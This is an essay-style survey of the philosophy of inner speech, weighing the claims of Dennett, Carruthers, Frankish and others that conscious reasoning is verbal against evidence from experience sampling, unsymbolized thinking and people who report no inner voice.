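# Human inner speech and the claim that conscious reasoning is verbal

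## Inner speech and the claim that reasoning is verbal

Inner speech is the experience of silently speaking or hearing words in a natural language. People also call it the inner voice, the internal monologue, self-talk or thinking in words. Philosophers have long given it a large part in reasoning. Plato has Socrates define thought as "the talk which the soul has with itself" (quoted in Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, 2013). Several recent philosophers defend a version of this idea, that conscious reasoning, or an important kind of it, consists in inner speech (the verbal view). Their opponents hold either that people can consciously think complete thoughts without words or images (the wordless view), or that inner speech is an aid to thinking that people use to different degrees and can replace (the tool view).

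Researchers mostly assumed that everyone has an inner voice, and, as Nedergaard and Lupyan remark in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), they treated its universality as a sign that it must matter. That assumption now looks doubtful. Studies that sample people's experience at random moments find that many people rarely talk to themselves silently, and some people say they never do. Whether this makes the claim that conscious reasoning is verbal false depends on which version of the claim is meant, and on some definitions that are easily confused.

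### What counts as inner speech

Hurlburt and colleagues give six everyday examples. Angela, driving near campus, notices a Thai restaurant and silently says "Thai food!" to herself, enthusiastically and in her own voice. Ellen, watching a police show, inwardly yells at the officers to turn their sirens off. Christine looks down and tells herself that her little toe is ugly. Of the six people, only Brian comes close to working something out. He tries out "I don't want to go" before a friend rings to invite him out. Plenty of inner speech is exclamation, complaint or pep talk, so frequent inner speech would not by itself show that a person reasons in words.

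In inner speech, some people feel themselves producing the words, while others seem to listen to a voice. Hurlburt uses the term "inner speaking" only for the first form. The words may form a full sentence or just one word, such as "Here!" when lost keys turn up, and they may run as a monologue or a conversation with oneself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a range from inner speech with a definite tone, accent and pitch to abstract forms with little or no sound. Someone whose inner speech is mostly clipped and nearly soundless might honestly answer "no" when asked if they have a voice in their head.

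A tighter definition is hard to find. In *Inner Speech* (2021), Langland-Hassan starts from a common one, the subjective experience of language without audible articulation, and tries to make it neutral between theories. He removes "subjective experience" because not every theorist thinks that inner speech must be conscious, but the remaining definition also covers printed words on a page. He then adds that the language must be inner, and allows that it may occur while a person talks aloud. This leaves "inner speech is inner language", which covers any language processing in the brain. He proposes treating such phrases as ways of pointing at something familiar, much as an ornithologist lists the markings of a new bird before knowing whether it is one species.

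For the question about reasoning, though, the definition of inner speech has to keep the experience, because three related things can each be present without it. The first is overt speech, including talking to oneself aloud, which is usually called private speech. The second is language ability. The adults with little inner speech whom Nedergaard and Lupyan tested had about as much schooling as their comparison group, and two of them held a doctorate or a law or medical degree. A questionnaire score for inner speech measures how readily people talk to themselves silently and is a poor guide to how well they can use language. The third is unconscious language processing. People speaking aloud choose words and build grammar without feeling any of it happen.

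Some philosophers extend the term to that unfelt processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023), Nikola Kompa uses it for any inner episode, conscious or not, that substantially engages the speech production system. In her sense, a person could have inner speech all day and never notice, which is impossible under the definition above. Two people can therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about whether someone "has inner speech".

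### Conscious reasoning and serial thought

Conscious reasoning is moving from one thought to another towards a conclusion while being aware of those thoughts. If someone suddenly remembers a name in the shower, the thought is conscious, but they didn't reach it by conscious reasoning. Philosophers usually separate two meanings of "aware". A thought is access-conscious if the person can use it in further reasoning, in decisions and in what they report. It is phenomenally conscious if having it feels like something. In *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, Krempel (2023) argues mainly about access. That seems the right place to begin with reasoning, since a thought that a person cannot use will not get them to a conclusion.

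In serial thought, each step depends on the one before it and begins only after that step is complete. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 mentally can work out 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 in either order, or conceivably both at once, but needs both results before adding them. The steps need not be conscious or in words, but psychologists often group being serial, conscious and verbal together. Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), describes a family of theories on which the mind has fast, implicit reasoning systems and also a "slow, serial, and explicit" one, which works consciously and, according to some of the theorists, in natural language. If these properties always occur together, evidence about one is evidence about the others, but if they can occur separately, a lack of inner speech is little evidence of whether the thinking was serial.

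In an invented example, Ines has to be at an office at eleven, fifteen minutes' walk from the station. The direct train gets in at 10:50. Another gets in at 10:35 but requires a change, with six minutes to make it. Ines, who talks to herself all day, describes her choice this way: "I said to myself, ten to eleven plus fifteen, that's five past, no good. What about the other one? Twenty-five to, plus fifteen, ten to eleven. Six minutes to change, I can do that. Right, platform four."

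Tomas, who has the same appointment and says he has never experienced inner speech, stood at the same board. "I looked at the direct one, and the walk at the other end, and it came out past eleven. The other one left some room. The change bothered me for a moment and then it didn't. I went to platform four." When pressed for the words that went through his mind, he says there were none until he had to tell the story.

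Tomas is an invented example, but a plausible one. Nedergaard told ScienceBlog's *The Silent Mind* that some people without an inner voice describe thinking in pictures, which they translate into words when they need to say something. Tomas can only report his wordless thinking in words, a difficulty that applies to the whole subject.

### Four claims of different strength

Inner speech might express thoughts that exist independently of it, help us think, or be the thinking itself. Carruthers, in *Conscious thinking* (1998), offers a test for the last of these, the constitutive claim. Suppose that "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel" goes through my mind and I then decide to walk to work. If the silent sentence causes the decision directly, it is itself the thought. If the brain must first translate it into a non-verbal event with the same content, which then causes the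 decision, the sentence only gave me access to the thought.

The strongest version, the universal claim, is that all conscious reasoning is inner speech. If it is true, Ines reasoned consciously and Tomas did not. Carruthers (1998) defends a version he calls relatively weak. He grants that someone working out how to fit awkward boxes into the boot of a car may think consciously in pictures, without language.

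A more common, restricted claim is that some kinds of conscious reasoning are inner speech. The strength of this claim depends largely on how much reasoning those kinds include. In 1998 Carruthers applied it to all conscious propositional thinking, meaning thought whose content can be stated in a that-clause, such as that the direct train gets in at 10:50 or that this is too late. This includes most of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. His 2002 paper mentions much narrower kinds. Perhaps people can do exact long division only by consciously manipulating imagined numerals, and perhaps a course in logic trains students to move between sentences in ways they would not have moved between the corresponding wordless thoughts. The philosopher Keith Frankish identifies another kind, in which a person frames a sentence in inner speech, decides to accept it, and afterwards holds to that commitment.

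The developmental claim is that language made serial thought possible as the child grew up or the species evolved. It doesn't require anyone to experience words when thinking afterwards. Its best-known source is Daniel Dennett's "Joycean machine", a serial process, largely made of language, that culture installs on the brain's parallel hardware. Dennett named it after James Joyce's stream-of-consciousness writing. Carruthers reads Dennett as making the stronger claim that the machine still runs on natural-language sentences in adults, but the developmental claim doesn't depend on this. As an example of how much thinking can outlast language, Carruthers cites a man whom the researcher Rosemary Varley studied. Brain damage had left him unable to produce or understand sentences, yet he drove, managed the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning.

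The weakest claim is that inner speech merely helps reasoning, which is the core of the tool view. Ines repeats "five past" to remember the time while she checks the other train, but she could have kept track on her fingers instead. Andy Clark's well-known version is slightly stronger. As Carruthers presents it, some long stretches of reasoning depend on language, because sentences reduce the load on memory and give the thinker something to reflect on, but none of the individual thoughts is a sentence.

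### The argument from variation

With these claims apart, the case against the verbal view fits into four steps.

1. If conscious reasoning is inner speech, then whoever lacks inner speech lacks conscious reasoning.
2. Some people rarely or never have inner speech.
3. Those people reason consciously about as much as anyone.
4. So conscious reasoning is not inner speech.

The logic is straightforward for people who never have inner speech, but harder for people who rarely have it. Someone who talks to themselves silently for a few minutes a day might do all their conscious reasoning in those minutes. In steps 2 and 3, the critic therefore has to show that such people reason consciously at moments when they have no inner speech.

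If the argument is sound, it refutes the universal claim, though a single genuine case would be enough to do that. Krempel makes this point against a similar claim, that conscious thought always involves mental images, including images of words. Carruthers had played down wordless thoughts because only some people report them, and Krempel replies that one such person would be enough. The larger number in step 3 still helps, because a single report is easy to dismiss as a mistake.

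Restricted claims are harder to refute, because step 3 must then concern the same kind of reasoning as the claim. Tomas's case counts against Carruthers's 1998 version only if he consciously thought, without words, that the direct train would make him late. It is not enough that he caught the right train, or even that he consciously pictured the morning running past eleven. Similarly, even a person with a gift for arithmetic and no inner speech would not refute the long-division version if she sees the numerals in her mind's eye.

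The argument does not count against the developmental claim. Tomas learned to talk like everyone else, and what language did for him at age four is compatible with his having no inner speech at forty. The argument does not count against the tool view either. If inner speech is a tool, we should expect people to differ in how much they use it, as they do in how much they write down.

### Three ways to resist it

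The argument depends on people's reports of their own experience, which may be wrong. Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the word anendophasia for a lack of the experience of inner speech, but Lind argues in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025) that the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all is unfounded. Perhaps a clipped "too late" did pass through Tomas's mind and he missed it. There is some reason to distrust people's general descriptions of themselves. In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* (2015), Alderson-Day and Fernyhough found that students reported more inner speech on questionnaires about their experience in general than when an app prompted them at random moments. A defender of the verbal view needs people to underestimate their inner speech, and these students seem to have overestimated it, but people who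 make one error could presumably make the other.

The evidence that these people reason consciously is also open to doubt. Nedergaard and Lupyan tested memory for word lists, rhyme judgments, switching between addition and subtraction, and telling silhouettes of cats and dogs apart. None of these is a test of reasoning. Even a good score on a reasoning test would show only that a person had reached the answer, not that they were aware of the steps. Perhaps the answer simply came to Tomas as he stared at the board, and he supplied the steps afterwards. Carruthers argued more generally in 1998 that people learn of their unspoken propositional thoughts only by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, and that those thoughts are therefore not conscious. Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?* raises a different worry, that people who truly lacked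 inner speech ought to plan and judge badly, as some stroke patients who lose it report doing. The page also allows that they may have found non-verbal ways to compensate, which is what a supporter of the tool view would say.

Finally, a defender can accept that Tomas felt no words but still claim that his reasoning was verbal. In 2002 Carruthers proposed that thinking which combines information from different areas of knowledge uses sentences that have vocabulary and grammar but no sound. Tomas's brain may have built "the direct train is too late" without voicing it. But on Carruthers's account a sentence without its sound is a non-conscious thought, so he can say that Tomas reasoned in language, but not that he did so consciously, and he must again doubt whether Tomas was aware of his steps. Other philosophers avoid this problem by explaining unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite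 thought without words, images or other symbols, as inner speech that stops early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggest that the speaker becomes conscious of the message before it has taken the form of sounds. Tomas's thoughts would then be both conscious and the beginnings of speech, though it is debatable how verbal a message is when only its content exists.

The Mount Royal page suggests using brain scans to look for activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which reliably becomes active during inner speech, and treats activity there as a challenge to the existence of anendophasia. But people could also show this activity if their brains formed sentences that they never experienced, in which case their reports of having no inner speech would still be accurate.

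## The view that conscious reasoning is inner speech

Daniel Dennett and Peter Carruthers both make language central to conscious reasoning, but they set out to solve different problems. Dennett wanted to know how a brain that does many things at once could produce a train of thought. Carruthers wanted to know how people can tell what they are thinking, and concluded that they can do so in the way they seem to only if some of their thoughts are sentences. People without inner speech are fairly easy to accommodate in Dennett's account but much harder to accommodate in Carruthers's.

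### Dennett's Joycean machine

According to Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the human brain had reached roughly its present size and shape by 150,000 years ago, before language, and most of what people now do with it is far more recent. Because ten thousand years is a very short time in evolution, he infers that people learned to use the old brain in new ways, much as new software gives an old computer new abilities.

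Dennett offers what he calls a "Just So" story about how this began. Early hominids who get stuck on a task ask others for help, and hearing a request often prompts a hominid who knows the answer to give it. One day, a hominid asks when nobody else is around, hears its own request and answers it. This is useful because one part of the brain may hold information that another part needs, with no nerve pathway between them. Speaking aloud and hearing the words connects the two parts by what Dennett calls a "virtual wire". Later hominids find that muttering works just as well, and then that silent speech does too, with the added benefit that others can't overhear it.

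Dennett thinks that silent self-talk still has the limits of the conversation it came from. It is slow because it uses large areas of the brain that evolved for producing and understanding audible speech. It handles one topic at a time, and at first it could deal only with what hominids could say to each other.

Dennett describes the result of this self-prompting as a virtual machine, which in computing means a set of rules that makes one machine behave like another. In his example, a mime who moves as though his arm were in plaster has a virtual cast. The brain has millions of channels active at once, but someone who has learned to prompt themselves in this way has one thought after another, much as a conventional computer processes instructions one at a time. Dennett finds this likeness unsurprising because, in his reconstruction, Alan Turing designed the serial computer by noticing the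 steps he took when doing a calculation himself: find the rule, apply it, write down the result, look at it, and decide what to do next. Dennett calls the virtual machine the Joycean machine, and it runs on a brain that nobody designed for it.

In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) attributes the serial order of conscious thought to shifting coalitions of specialist circuits. He thinks these circuits evolved for jobs such as grasping, throwing and recognising faces, and came to work in succession through culture, not because natural selection wired a serial processor into the brain.

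The hominid story shows at most that self-questioning could have arisen this way, which is all that Dennett claims for it. Carruthers objected in 2002 that Dennett underrates minds without language. *Homo erectus* survived in harsh tundra, presumably without speech, and later members of the species made stone tools whose makers had to keep the finished shape in mind and plan two or more strikes ahead. If so, people could plan in steps before they had the machine that supposedly let them do it. Dennett had raised a similar difficulty in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), where he asked how people could have tamed fire, probably hundreds of thousands of years before they could talk. He suggested that a fire might be tended either the way beavers build dams, with routines that need little understanding, or the way we do it. That might explain fire-tending, but a stone breaks differently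 each time, so a fixed routine is a poor explanation of toolmaking.

Dennett's theory seems more plausible when applied only to reasoning, but he applies it to human consciousness as a whole, which he describes as a complex of memes, units of culture that spread by imitation. Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, objects that "consciousness" names several different things, and that the theory is false of some and banal of others. It is hard to believe that culture gave people the feeling of pain, but easier to believe that it taught them to reason in steps. That would not be banal, because the ability might have turned out to be innate.

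### How much of the machine is made of words

Talking to oneself is only one of the methods in Dennett's hominid story. He also imagines a hominid idly drawing two parallel lines on the floor of his cave. The lines remind him of the banks of a river he has to cross later, and so of the vine rope he needs to take. Dennett suggests that people could have moved from such drawings to private diagrams in the mind's eye, just as they moved from talking aloud to talking silently.

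He adds an anecdote about patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. A patient feels a pencil with his left hand, so only the right hemisphere gets the information, and it cannot name the object. The left hand then digs the pencil's point into the palm. Some pain fibres run to the left hemisphere, which can produce speech, and the patient says that the object is sharp, perhaps a pen or a pencil. He frowns at "pen" and smiles at "pencil", which lets him identify the object. The patient has passed information between the hemispheres through pain and facial expressions, and needed words only for the guesses.

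In 1993 Dennett wrote that language carries most of the memes that shape a mind, but that wordless images carry some too. This commits him to the view that language started the machine and still supplies much of its material. Carruthers reads him as claiming that the adult machine runs on sentences, which is a stronger claim than these passages support.

The 1994 lecture comes closer to that reading. Dennett asks his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, and says that people often set themselves such tasks, "not out loud, but definitely in words". He then wonders whether a chimpanzee could do it without words. He does not say that no human could, but someone with no inner speech who decides to picture the man with the dustbin, and does, would be a counterexample to "definitely in words", though not to Dennett's account of the machine itself. Dennett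 also thought it likely that no creature without a language could think of the things he had so far made his listeners think of. That does not rule out Tomas, the invented traveller who never experiences inner speech, because Tomas has learned a language.

### Carruthers's choice between language and elimination

Carruthers's argument does not depend on any account of origins. His 1998 paper applies it only to propositional thoughts, the kind one can state in a that-clause, and not to thinking in pictures. Slightly simplified, the argument is as follows.

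1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker knows of it immediately, without self-interpretation, and so in a different way from how they know other people's thoughts.
2. A propositional thought either comes out in inner speech or does not. If it does, the inner sentence either is (part of) the thought or merely expresses it.
3. If the sentence merely expresses the thought, the thinker learns of the thought by interpreting the sentence, so the thought is not conscious.
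4. If the thought does not come out in inner speech, the thinker learns of it by self-interpretation, so it is not conscious either.
5. So if people have conscious propositional thoughts at all, sentences of inner speech are part of them.
6. People do have conscious propositional thoughts.
7. So natural language is part of conscious thinking.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts the premises about access but rejects the conclusion has to deny that there is any conscious propositional thinking. This denial is the "elimination" in the paper's title. Carruthers thought accepting the conclusion was somewhat more reasonable, but said he would be content to have shown that people face this choice.

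Carruthers's argument depends heavily on the requirement that people know their conscious thoughts immediately. He supports it by contrasting consciously thinking a jealous thought with realising, from one's own behaviour, that one must be jealous. Immediate knowledge in his sense can involve plenty of brain processing, as seeing a tomato does, but not inference that draws on the person's beliefs about their situation. He tells readers who reject the requirement that they can stop there or, better, read on to see what accepting it would commit them to.

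Some readers should accept that offer. If a thought counts as conscious whenever a person can report it and use it in reasoning and decisions, Tomas's wordless thought "that's too late", which leads him to go to another platform, may qualify even if he needs a little self-interpretation to report it. Carruthers would reply that this definition is too broad, because the person who works out that they are jealous can report their jealousy too. But that person had to discover the jealousy from their behaviour, whereas Tomas was apparently using his thought all along.

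#### Why an inner sentence cannot merely express the thought

According to Carruthers, most cognitive scientists think of inner speech as a kind of internal message. The brain first has a thought in its own code, which philosophers call Mentalese, and then translates it into a silent sentence, which makes the person aware of the thought. If the sentence is "I just have time to get to the bank", the brain has to work out whether "bank" means a place that keeps money or the side of a river. It uses context, such as what the person has been planning and whether there is a river nearby, just as it does when somebody else says the sentence. So if the sentence only expresses the thought, people know their own thoughts in much the same way as they know other people's.

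In his argument about unspoken thoughts, Carruthers denies that people can know their unspoken intentions directly. If he is right, they have to work out which bank they meant. It wouldn't help if the sentence carried the meaning of the thought that caused it, because whichever part of the brain uses the sentence has no access to that thought. If it did, it wouldn't need the sentence. Likewise, a thought causes what a speaker says aloud, but that alone doesn't tell a listener what the speaker meant.

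Carruthers accepts that an inner sentence needs interpreting even if it is the thought, but says that what matters is when this happens. If the sentence only reports a thought, the thought has already had its effects, or could have had them, before anyone interprets the report. If the sentence is the thought, the brain interprets it first, and the interpreted sentence then produces those effects. When Ines, the traveller who talks to herself all day, silently says "Six minutes to change", she hears it as being about trains rather than clothes, and the interpreted sentence causes her to go to platform four.

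This makes the argument depend on a causal claim that we can't check by introspection. Ines would have the same experience if a thought in Mentalese had caused her to go to the platform and the sentence had followed a moment later.

#### Why an unspoken thought cannot be conscious

Carruthers grants that people could in principle know their wordless thoughts directly. The brain might be built so that thinking something in Mentalese automatically made the person ready to think "I have just thought that", without needing words. He argues that people are not built this way, and that what feels like direct knowledge of a wordless thought is very fast self-interpretation.

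His evidence comes mostly from experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous. People choosing among identical shirts tend to prefer those on the right, but say they chose by colour or quality. People are also poor at saying which parts of a job application influenced them, and observers who only hear about the study make the same mistakes as the participants. This suggests that both groups are guessing from common-sense psychology, although none of them feel that they are. In a split-brain case, experimenters flash the instruction "Walk!" to the right hemisphere alone, and the patient gets up. When asked what he is doing, he says he is going to fetch a Coke.

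Most of these experiments test people's explanations of what they did. Someone could be wrong about why they chose a shirt and still be right that they were thinking it looked soft. The split-brain case is better evidence because the patient invents a present intention, but his brain is unusual. Carruthers argues that it is simpler to suppose that people always interpret themselves than that they sometimes do and sometimes know their thoughts directly, with no way to feel the difference. He does not claim that the experiments prove this. His argument is reasonable, but it gives only modest support to the claim that no wordless propositional thought is ever conscious.

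### Language as the link between modules

Ruling out the alternatives leaves open how a silent sentence could function as a thought, and Carruthers described three possibilities. People might learn some inferences that they can make only when the thoughts are in sentence form. Some propositional thoughts might be in natural language even when unconscious. Or people might deliberately adopt sentences as premises, as Frankish proposed. Carruthers admitted that anyone who accepts his conclusion must also accept one of these accounts.

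By 2002 he was mainly interested in the possibility of unconscious sentences. He assumed that the mind contains modules, specialised systems that each draw conclusions about one subject, such as physical objects, other people's minds, living things or the shape of one's surroundings. Something then has to combine these conclusions, and he proposed that the language faculty does so by building a sentence with parts from several modules. It can do this because grammar lets a speaker put one phrase inside another, whatever the two phrases are about.

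Visual images can also combine subjects, but Carruthers thought they were poorly suited to this role because vision gives the modules information but receives none from them. Language does both, since people understand speech and also produce it. If the brain turns the combined sentence into imagined sound, it becomes inner speech. The comprehension system then processes it much as it would someone else's remark and makes it available to the modules.

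Part of the evidence is archaeological. Early humans made good stone tools, but apparently no special weapons for particular animals and no tools of bone or antler, which suggests that they did not combine their knowledge of animals with their knowledge of toolmaking. Carruthers thought that they began to combine such knowledge around the time language emerged, some 100,000 years ago. He called this evidence circumstantial, and it depends on an uncertain date for the emergence of language.

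He gave more weight to an experiment by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues. They hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall, spun people round until they were disoriented, and asked them to find it. Adults normally combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. Like rats and small children, adults who had to repeat a stream of speech during the task often searched the diagonally opposite corner, which has the same shape. Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe later found that people given explicit instructions could use the colour even while repeating speech, which makes it hard to argue that only language can combine the two kinds of information.

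The cross-modular theory also changes the role of inner speech. In the 1998 argument, inner speech was the medium of conscious propositional thinking. In 2002, Carruthers said that this could not be language's most basic role in thought, because sentences had to combine information before anyone could hear them in inner speech.

### What Carruthers took from the early samples

In the early 1990s Russell Hurlburt published studies in which people carried a beeper and noted what they were experiencing each time it sounded. In 1998 Carruthers used these studies mainly to show that inner speech exists, since every subject had reported at least some. In 2002 he reported that, among subjects without schizophrenia, inner speech occurred in between 7 and 80 per cent of each person's samples, and in more than half for most people. He concluded that it might fill more than half of someone's conscious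 waking life, which he called "well-nigh continuous". He warned that the groups were small, and that people might report words because they expect thought to be in words.

He used the figures to challenge the view that language is only for communication. If inner speech fills so much of the day, it would be odd if it did almost nothing. But much of this inner speech may be like Christine's remark about her toe, and later sampling has produced lower figures.

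If conscious propositional thinking is inner speech, the person who reported inner speech in only 7 per cent of samples was thinking that way at most about that often. Carruthers could accept this, since the person might have been picturing or feeling things the rest of the time. But some of Hurlburt's subjects also reported definite thoughts without words. Carruthers trusted these people about their inner speech but explained their wordless thoughts as self-interpretation, an explanation that Hurlburt rejects. Carruthers can consistently treat the two kinds of report differently, because on his theory people have direct access to images, including images of speech, but not to wordless thoughts. The samples therefore support him only if one already accepts the theory.

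### From language to elimination

Carruthers eventually chose the second option in the title of his paper "Conscious thinking: language or elimination?" A difficulty for the first option already appears in "The involvement of language in conscious thinking", a chapter of his 1996 book. Someone can imagine a squeaky voice saying "Grass is purple" without believing it. Whether an inner sentence is a judgment, a fantasy or an idle phrase depends on its causes and effects. Carruthers doubted that people can always tell which it is by introspection alone, and conceded that they must sometimes interpret themselves to find out.

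This concession is awkward for Carruthers, who requires that people know their conscious thoughts without interpretation. Ines hears "five past, no good" immediately, but if she has to interpret herself to know that she judged it, then by his standard she did not consciously judge it.

In later work, including *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he generalized that conclusion, arguing that judgments, decisions and intentions are always unconscious and that only sensory or sense-like states, such as feelings, images and inner speech, are conscious. He also came to doubt that an inner sentence ever has the right effects to be a judgment or decision. When Ines says to herself "Right, platform four", the sentence does not by itself settle what she will do, because it leads her to the platform only with the help of further unconscious states, such as a wish to do what she has told herself to do. Those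 states, together with whatever they lead to, are better candidates for the decision than the sentence is.

The person who made the best-known recent argument for the verbal view later gave up the view, though he kept most of the premises. His argument that we must either accept the verbal view or deny that conscious reasoning exists may be as strong as before, but someone else would now have to defend the verbal view.

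### Frankish and reasoning as something people do

Keith Frankish's account develops an old distinction of Dennett's between beliefs, which people simply have, and opinions, which they make up their minds to hold. As Carruthers presents it, someone who adopts a sentence of inner speech as a premise and sticks to it will behave very much as if they had believed it all along. Frankish calls this a virtual belief. In his account the whole person operates on the sentences, for reasons, whereas in the other accounts a mechanism inside the brain does this.

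On this view, conscious reasoning is a deliberate activity in which people say things to themselves to get a response. Frankish's reasoner resembles Dennett's hominid who asked for help in an empty cave, but has a better idea of what to ask. Ines, for example, asks herself "What about the other one?" She does not know how her brain retrieves the time of the other train, just as she would not know if a friend had asked. Her skill lies in asking the right question next and remembering that she has already ruled out the direct train.

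The objection from Carruthers's later work applies here. If a person acts on an inner sentence only because they unconsciously want to keep their commitments, the sentence does not settle anything by itself. Frankish can accept this more easily than Carruthers could. A signature on a contract also takes effect only because people and courts treat contracts as binding, but signing is still how a person makes the commitment.

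Like Dennett, Frankish does not restrict this activity to words. In a passage from the magazine *Psyche*, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Did the Human Mind Originate in Telling Ourselves Stories?* (2020), he says that early humans also stimulated their own minds by drawing pictures and visualising them. In his account, what he calls the conscious mind grew out of self-generated speech "and other imagery", together with people's reactions to it. Including imagery makes the theory easier to defend, but also less of a verbal view. If a sketch can do the same job as a sentence, then self-prompting is what matters, and speech is the most versatile way to do it.

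### Machery's objection

A simpler argument for the verbal view is that people look into their own minds and find sentences there. In *You Don't Know How You Think* (2005), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that this confuses what a mental state represents with what it is made of. Someone who pictures a red triangle has nothing red or triangular in their brain. Someone who hears a silent sentence has an auditory image of a sentence. They know what the image represents, but they cannot tell by introspection whether the state in their brain is built like a sentence, a picture or neither.

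Machery objects that conscious thinking would appear to be in natural language even if it were going on in some other form. The objection is a good one against anyone who argues straight from introspection, as Carruthers comes close to doing in the 1996 chapter. He begins there from the "introspective datum" that much conscious thinking appears to be in natural language, and looks for the theory that best preserves the appearance.

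Defenders of the view can best answer the charge of confusion by not relying on how inner speech seems to the person having it. Carruthers said in 1998 that hearing meaning in inner speech does not show that the sentence is the thought, because the sentence must also have the thought's causes and effects. An image of a sentence could have these whatever the brain makes it from. Someone who does long division by picturing the numerals is calculating with numerals in the relevant sense, even if nothing in the brain is shaped like them. But defenders still have to show that the image has these causes and effects, and neither introspection nor counts of inner speech from beeper studies can show that.

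Machery's objection also weakens the case against the verbal view. If hearing inner sentences is no evidence that one thinks in sentences, neither is their absence evidence against it. Someone who holds that Tomas reasons in soundless English can cite Machery in support, but cannot then use Ines's inner speech as evidence that she reasons in English.

### What they would say about a reasoner without inner speech

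Dennett has the least to explain about Tomas's choice of train. If Tomas pictured the journey, he was using the kind of mental diagram that, in Dennett's account, began as drawings on the cave floor. The account also covers sketching the journey on his hand or muttering. The harder case for Dennett is a competent reasoner who reports neither inner words nor images and doesn't talk or draw their way through problems. He could say that this person's specialist circuits still take turns in an order acquired while learning to talk. But that answer would leave nothing of the loop in which people prompt themselves and respond, which was supposed to explain how the machine works.

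Carruthers's 1998 view allows for Tomas to reason consciously in pictures. If Tomas instead says he was aware of thinking, without words or pictures, that the train would be too late, then on this view he may well be right that he had the thought, but it was not conscious. Tomas would find this strange, because by Carruthers's own account the thought seemed as immediate to him as any conscious thought would. How well Tomas reasons is not evidence either way, since unconscious thinking can be competent.

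On the cross-modular theory, Tomas may have combined the timetable and the walk in a sentence he never heard. On Carruthers's later view there is little to explain, because neither Ines nor Tomas consciously judged or decided anything. Ines consciously heard some sentences, Tomas consciously had whatever images or feelings he had, and both decided unconsciously.

Frankish can allow that Tomas reasons deliberately in some other medium, but his theory suggests a test. Tomas would assume, for the sake of argument, that the 10:35 will be late, and keep to that assumption while replanning the morning without speaking or writing. Most people would do this by telling themselves "suppose it's late". If Tomas can do it just as well without inner words, then inner speech is not necessary even for adopting a premise and keeping to it, the part of reasoning where a sentence seems most useful.

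## The view that conscious thought can be wordless

On the wordless view, Tomas, the invented traveller who has no inner speech, may be right that he consciously thought, without a sentence or a picture, that the direct train would be too late. Philosophers have not been able to settle by introspection whether such thoughts occur. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) quotes Charles Siewert, who was walking to a restaurant cashier when it struck him that writing a book had made the world seem full of examples of its topic, much as becoming a parent had once made it seem full of babies. He was sure that he had put none of this into words. William Robinson replied that he had such moments too, but that his included a few silent key words, perhaps a vague diagram, and a feeling of satisfaction.

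Hurlburt tried to improve on this with his beeper method, descriptive experience sampling (DES). An interviewer questions each participant about some six sampled moments within a day of their occurrence, and repeats this over several days. Many participants report unsymbolized thinking, which appears in about a quarter of samples.

### Abigail and the pickup truck

Hurlburt and Akhter define an unsymbolized thought as one that is explicit and differentiated but contains no words, images or other symbols. In their first example, Abigail is wondering whether her friend Julio will drive his car or his pickup truck when he gives her a ride that afternoon. The thought is explicit because she knows what it is about, and differentiated because she knows she is wondering which vehicle he will drive, rather than thinking about his driving habits or whether she likes him. But she doesn't experience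 the words "Julio" or "truck", or a picture of either.

The commentator Persaud asked whether people who report wordless thoughts know only the topic of their thought. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon*, answered with the case of Dorothy, who was dragging her feet noisily along a carpeted hall. Dorothy said that "it sounds like an old lady" fitted her thought better than "I sound like an old lady", although she had experienced neither sentence. This is a very fine distinction for a wordless thought to contain, and she may have added it while trying to describe the thought.

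Evelyn's interview is more convincing. She was watching an advertisement for NetZero, an internet provider, and wondering whether it was cheaper than Cox Cable. She worded the thought four or five different ways for the interviewer, all with the same meaning. People who report inner speech soon learn to give the exact words and mostly stick to them, so Evelyn's changing phrases suggest that she put the thought into words only when she reported it.

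Hurlburt and Akhter distinguish unsymbolized thoughts from feelings, intentions, hunches and bodily events. In one of their examples, Dorothy could tell her thought apart from her tiredness and the sound of her feet. An unsymbolized thought is also not a half-formed sentence or the sense of understanding that comes with hearing a sentence.

People new to Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) often call a wordless thought a "feeling" because they assume that thoughts must have words, and the interviewer has to help them work out whether they mean an emotion. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that interviewers could influence participants' answers in doing so, and that most DES studies come from Hurlburt and his colleagues. But some participants don't assume that thoughts need words, and they report wordless ones without difficulty.

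Hurlburt and Akhter call unsymbolized thinking an experience because, they say, people are directly aware of it and do not have to infer it. Evelyn was holding a heavy crystal mug when the beeper sounded, and told the interviewer that she always pays attention to the mug. When asked about that exact moment, she said that she had been aware only of the price question. She knew that she was holding the mug, but this was not part of her experience. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, Abigail's wondering was as present to her as a picture of the truck would have been. They take no position on how the brain produces such an experience, or on whether that process uses words.

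### Krempel's argument

Krempel argues against the claim that every conscious thought involves mental imagery, which she takes to be experience that resembles perception but occurs without the thing perceived. Carruthers and Jesse Prinz, who both defend the claim, treat inner speech as imagery of spoken words. On their view, an abstract thought that nobody could picture is conscious only if it occurs in inner speech.

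1. If conscious thoughts need imagery, nobody has a conscious thought without it.
2. Some people report definite thoughts that came without imagery, and total aphantasics report that they never have imagery in any of the senses.
3. These reports are largely correct.
4. The thoughts are conscious, at least in the access sense.
5. So conscious thoughts do not need imagery.

The thoughts count against the verbal view only if they are also wordless. Abigail reports thinking without words. Total aphantasics report having no imagery, which rules out words only if inner speech has to be imagery.

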